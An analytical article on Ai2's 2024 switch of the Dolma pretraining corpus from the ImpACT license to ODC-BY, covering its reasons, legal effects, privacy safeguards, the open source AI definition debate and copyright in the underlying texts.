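Ai2 kept Dolma under the ImpACT license for eight months. On April 15, 2024, it switched to ODC-BY, a standard database license from 2010. The change removed the bans on certain uses and on redistribution, as well as the requirement for impact reports.

### The reasons Ai2 gave

In its announcement, Ai2 wrote that researchers had used Dolma in ways it had not expected. Some tried to predict which data the developers of closed models had trained on. Others trained multilingual models or tested training methods that need less computation. After hearing from researchers, Ai2 concluded that such work needed "a more flexible license".

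Under ImpACT, a team that had accepted the terms could do all three kinds of work internally without filing a report, but difficulties began when it wanted to publish.

Researchers who want to infer a closed model's training data can first test their method on a model whose training corpus is public, so they can check the results. Other teams need the same documents to repeat the test. Under ImpACT, the researchers could not post unmodified documents from Dolma, and it was unclear whether a sample counted as a derivative.

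Dolma is almost entirely in English, so a team training a multilingual model has to add text from other sources, each with its own terms. Under the ImpACT license, a team that published the mixture would also have had to attach Ai2's six bans to it. The team could not have done this if the mixture contained any CC BY-SA text.

Work on cheaper training often involves many small models. If each one was a derivative of Dolma, as AI2 maintained in its overview of the licenses, each release needed its own impact report and a license containing the six bans. The bans were probably the greater burden, because the report was short and the bans prevented a team from using an ordinary open license.

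Ai2's reason is therefore believable, but it would also have justified a smaller change. Ai2 could have moved Dolma to the low-risk tier of its own ImpACT license, which allowed people to share unmodified copies and by then had looser reporting requirements. Ai2 did not explain why that tier was not flexible enough.

Ai2 also did not say how many impact reports it had received, whether anyone had broken the terms, or how many people had complained, so it is hard to tell whether the restrictions had prevented any harm. It did refer to how users had been "accessing" Dolma, which may mean that the sign-up form was a nuisance.

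The timing suggests another possible reason, which Ai2 did not mention. Ai2 released Dolma 1.7 within two days of the switch. According to the dataset's documentation, as shown in maike8888's file comparison, more than a third of that version's 2.3 trillion tokens came from nine new sources, most of them compiled by other teams. RefinedWeb, a web corpus from the developers of Falcon, supplied about a fifth of the total. They had released it under ODC-BY, which bans added restrictions. Text from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange came under CC BY-SA, which has a similar rule. If Ai2 had kept ImpACT for the new version, it would have had more trouble with other people's licenses than before.

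### What ODC-BY permits and requires

Open Data Commons, which publishes standard licenses for data, wrote ODC-BY to license any copyright in the database, license the separate database right that exists in Europe, and form a contract with the user. Ai2's copyright in Dolma was thin and it probably had no European database right, so the contract matters most. This was also true under ImpACT, but Ai2 has much less to enforce under ODC-BY.

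Under ODC-BY, users may copy Dolma, extract parts of it, modify it, merge it with other data and pass it on, anywhere and without payment. These rights include commercial use and "do not exclude any field of endeavour", so a military surveillance contractor may use Dolma on the same terms as a university. The quoted wording is close to the Open Source Initiative's rule for software.

A user's duties depend on what they publish. Anyone who publishes Dolma or a modified version must do so under ODC-BY, include the license or a link to it, and keep the existing notices. Anyone who publishes what Open Data Commons calls a "produced work", such as a text or an image made from the contents, may license it differently but must tell the people who encounter it that its content came from Dolma. A user who publishes nothing doesn't have to give credit.

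A trained model doesn't fit either category well. Open Data Commons describes a produced work as the result of "a search or other query", but training is not much like a search, and weights aren't much like a database. Under ImpACT, a similar uncertainty made it unclear whether six bans applied to the model. The main question under ODC-BY is whether the developer must include a sentence crediting Dolma, which most researchers would do anyway.

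Ai2 described the new duties more loosely than the license does. It wrote that a derivative must credit Dolma but does not have to be under ODC-BY. That is correct for a produced work, but the license requires a modified database to be under ODC-BY and forbids further restrictions. The discrepancy is unlikely to cause much trouble, since Ai2 could hardly sue someone for doing what it had publicly said they could do, but a cautious user would follow the license.

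ODC-BY also replaces the chain of agreements that ImpACT depended on. Everyone who receives Dolma gets a license directly from Ai2, no matter who supplied the copy. If the supplier breaks the terms, later recipients keep their rights.

The change is also hard to reverse. Ai2 can stop distributing Dolma or offer it under different terms, but it cannot end the license of anyone who complies with ODC-BY. It therefore could not impose the six bans again on people who already have the files.

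| | ImpACT, medium risk (Version 1.0) | ODC-BY |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | Six | None |
| Sharing unmodified copies | No | Yes |
| Sharing a modified dataset | Yes, with the six bans | Yes, under ODC-BY |
| Impact report | Before releasing a derivative | None |
| Later recipients | Bound through their supplier's terms | Licensed directly by Ai2 |
| Serious breach | 30 days to fix it after notice, then Ai2 may end the license | License ends at once, but returns if the user stops the breach in time |
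| Claims by third parties | User must defend and compensate Ai2 | No such duty |
| Copyright in individual texts | Not addressed separately | Expressly excluded |

### Publishing the filtered corpus under ODC-BY

The university laboratory that kept only Dolma's medical pages can now publish its corpus with a link to ODC-BY and the existing notices, without filing a report or writing bans into its terms. It no longer has to work out how much it must change Dolma before the result counts as a derivative, because ODC-BY also allows exact copies. A collaborator at another university can get the files directly from the laboratory.

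The laboratory can also add CC BY-SA articles from a medical encyclopedia, because ODC-BY applies to the collection and leaves each article under its own license. For the same reason, the switch largely settled hac541309's question about Wikipedia.

But the laboratory may have lost the ability to add its own protections. Under ImpACT, for example, it could have added to Ai2's six rules one forbidding recipients from trying to identify patients whose stories appear in the corpus. The text of ODC-BY forbids it from restricting recipients' rights under the license, although Ai2's announcement suggests that the laboratory could choose different terms.

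### People who already had Dolma

Ai2 let existing users treat their copies as licensed under ODC-BY without downloading them again. People who had already made derivatives could keep the ImpACT terms or choose others.

This did not remove the bans everywhere. If a laboratory had released a filtered version of Dolma under ImpACT-style terms, the people who accepted those terms had made their promises to the laboratory and presumably stayed bound until it changed the terms. Ai2 did not say whether people who had filed impact reports still had to keep them up to date.

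Someone who had lost their ImpACT license for a forbidden use could apparently have downloaded Dolma again under ODC-BY, which withholds rights for past violations of ODC-BY but not of earlier licenses. Ai2 never reported ending anyone's license, so this may not have affected anybody.

### Protection for people in the text

Ai2 kept the safeguards that did not depend on the license. It had already filtered the files to remove personal information and hateful content, and people could still ask it to remove documents about them. In the announcement, Ai2 cited this filtering as a precaution but admitted that the technology was imperfect.

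Some filtering had become more thorough since the first release. By version 1.6, according to the 2024 paper by Soldaini and colleagues, the team was also scanning code for passwords and similar secrets and removing any file that contained one. But the corpus also held a more personal kind of text, because the team had added about 378 million Reddit posts and comments, none of which were in version 1.0. The team excluded 26,123 forums that were banned or unsuitable for work, and deleted any post in which it found an email address, phone number or IP address.

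Dolma no longer has use restrictions or access controls. In July 2026, its Hugging Face page showed the ODC-BY label and no agreement for users to accept. Without a sign-up form, Ai2 has no list of new users to email about a critical update. Anyone may also repost an old version, including documents that Ai2 has since removed at someone's request.

In the 2023 data sheet, Soldaini and colleagues cited both the use restrictions and the limited access as protection for people in the data. The ethics section of the June 2024 version of the paper describes expert advice, masking, toxicity filtering and tools for requesting removal, but no limits on what users may do. The team also considered systems, such as data trusts, in which data owners would give explicit consent. They decided against these for the time being because no leading model had been trained that way and they wanted a corpus that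 resembled the ones developers actually used.

Most of the protections lost in the move to ODC-BY had probably done little for the people whose information is in Dolma. The access form had not screened anyone, and none of the six bans covered personal information. The ban on redistribution was more useful, at least in principle, because once Ai2 deleted a document, later users could get it only if someone broke the terms.

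### Whether OLMo now counted as open source

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) was drafting a definition of open source AI when Ai2 changed the license, and participants disagreed over whether it should require developers to release training data. In *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, a mid-2024 thread on OSI's forum, spotaws argued that OLMo should fail either way because Dolma's ImpACT license "does not meet any definition of open data that I am aware of". Another member, nick, pointed out that Ai2 had since switched to ODC-BY and thought OLMo probably met the draft definition. juliaferraioli, who wanted OSI to require the data, agreed that OLMo would now qualify even under that stricter standard.

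The switch clearly mattered to people who insisted on open data, but it may have made no difference to the Open Source Initiative's (OSI) verdict on OLMo. OSI's report on its Open Source AI Definition lists OLMo among the systems that passed its review, along with Pythia, T5, Amber and CrystalCoder. The definition requires detailed information about the training data, but not the data itself. Pythia passed even though its corpus, the Pile, was no longer officially available after a copyright complaint. OLMo might therefore have passed with Dolma still under ImpACT, but nobody tested this because volunteers did most of the reviews in May 2024, after the switch.

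Restrictions on a model itself had a clearer effect. According to the Open Source Initiative (OSI), BLOOM would have met the Open Source AI Definition under a different license. Danish Contractor, who had worked on BLOOM's governance, objected to this kind of result while the definition was still a draft. OSI's *Open Source AI Definition* update of May 27, 2024 summarizes his argument that people would think less of models like BLOOM, whose developers had disclosed a great deal but restricted some uses, than of models like Mistral's, whose developers had disclosed much less. He thought this would discourage openness. OSI answered that users need both access and unrestricted rights, and that a release offering only one of them is not open source.

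### Copyright in the texts

Another forum participant disputed the favorable verdict on OLMo. They said that Dolma's compilers, like the Pile's, were using some data in ways inconsistent with its license, because nobody had checked the rights to everything in C4.

Later in 2024, Nathan Lambert of Ai2 conceded in Interconnects' *On the current definition of open-source AI* that only some of Dolma was entirely clear of questions about copyright and personal data. He gave this as a reason not to require open data for open source AI, since the requirement could push developers into distributing material illegally. He also asked what would happen to an "open source" dataset if its publisher later had to remove someone's personal data to comply with European law.

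*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) calls a text openly licensed only if its copyright holder has released it on terms that meet the Open Definition. ODC-BY does not extend to the individual documents in a corpus, whose authors still control the copyright. The ODC-BY label on Dolma therefore does not mean that the articles inside are free to reuse. The paper makes the same point about FineWeb and TxT360, two other web corpora under ODC-BY. Luca Soldaini, the lead author of the Dolma papers, also co-wrote this one, so the criticism does not come only from outside Ai2.

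Collecting text that was actually openly licensed also took the team a lot of work. For web pages, it searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for signs of a Creative Commons license. Many matches were misleading, since a page might credit a single Creative Commons photograph and contain nothing else under such a license. So the team checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand and kept only those where all the content was under a Creative Commons license. It also filtered peS2o, one of Dolma's sources, because the ODC-BY label on the whole collection did not show which papers were openly licensed.

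It then trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the result, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. Both performed about as well as the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2, which Meta had trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of computation. Developers could therefore do without most of Dolma's web text at that scale, but the experiment does not show whether enough openly licensed text exists for much larger models.

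Kandpal and colleagues are right about ODC-BY, but their argument applies equally to ImpACT, which also gave users no rights in the individual texts. After the switch, users no longer have to compensate Ai2 for third-party claims. But if they repost the corpus, as ODC-BY allows, they are distributing millions of other people's texts themselves, and would need their own defense, such as fair use, if one of those people sued.

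### Ai2's licenses since the switch

Ai2 has continued to use ODC-BY for its pretraining data. It released Dolma 1.7 under ODC-BY and the model trained on it under Apache 2.0, according to VentureBeat's *AI2's open source OLMo model gets a more diversified dataset* (2024). It also used ODC-BY in 2025 for Dolma 3, the corpus for its Olmo 3 models.

Ai2 did not retire ImpACT when it moved Dolma to ODC-BY. According to access notices on Hugging Face, one Ai2 model was still in ImpACT's medium-risk tier in July 2024, and Paloma, Ai2's dataset for testing language models, was still in the low-risk tier in January 2025. It is unclear whether Ai2 has since dropped ImpACT altogether.

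The move to ODC-BY left Dolma with looser terms than Paloma for at least nine months, even though Ai2 had rated Dolma the greater risk. People could use Dolma for anything, while Paloma's users had to accept a list of forbidden uses. Ai2 did not say it had reassessed Dolma's risk. It seems more likely that Ai2 put the number of people who wanted to build on Dolma ahead of the rating.

Ai2 still writes its own terms for some services. Its license for the Asta Scientific Corpus Tool, in force in March 2026, limits how many requests a user can make and allows Ai2 to monitor use for compliance and permanently block people who keep trying to get around the limits. Ai2 can enforce these terms directly because users have to go through its servers, whereas someone who has downloaded Dolma can use it without further access to them.
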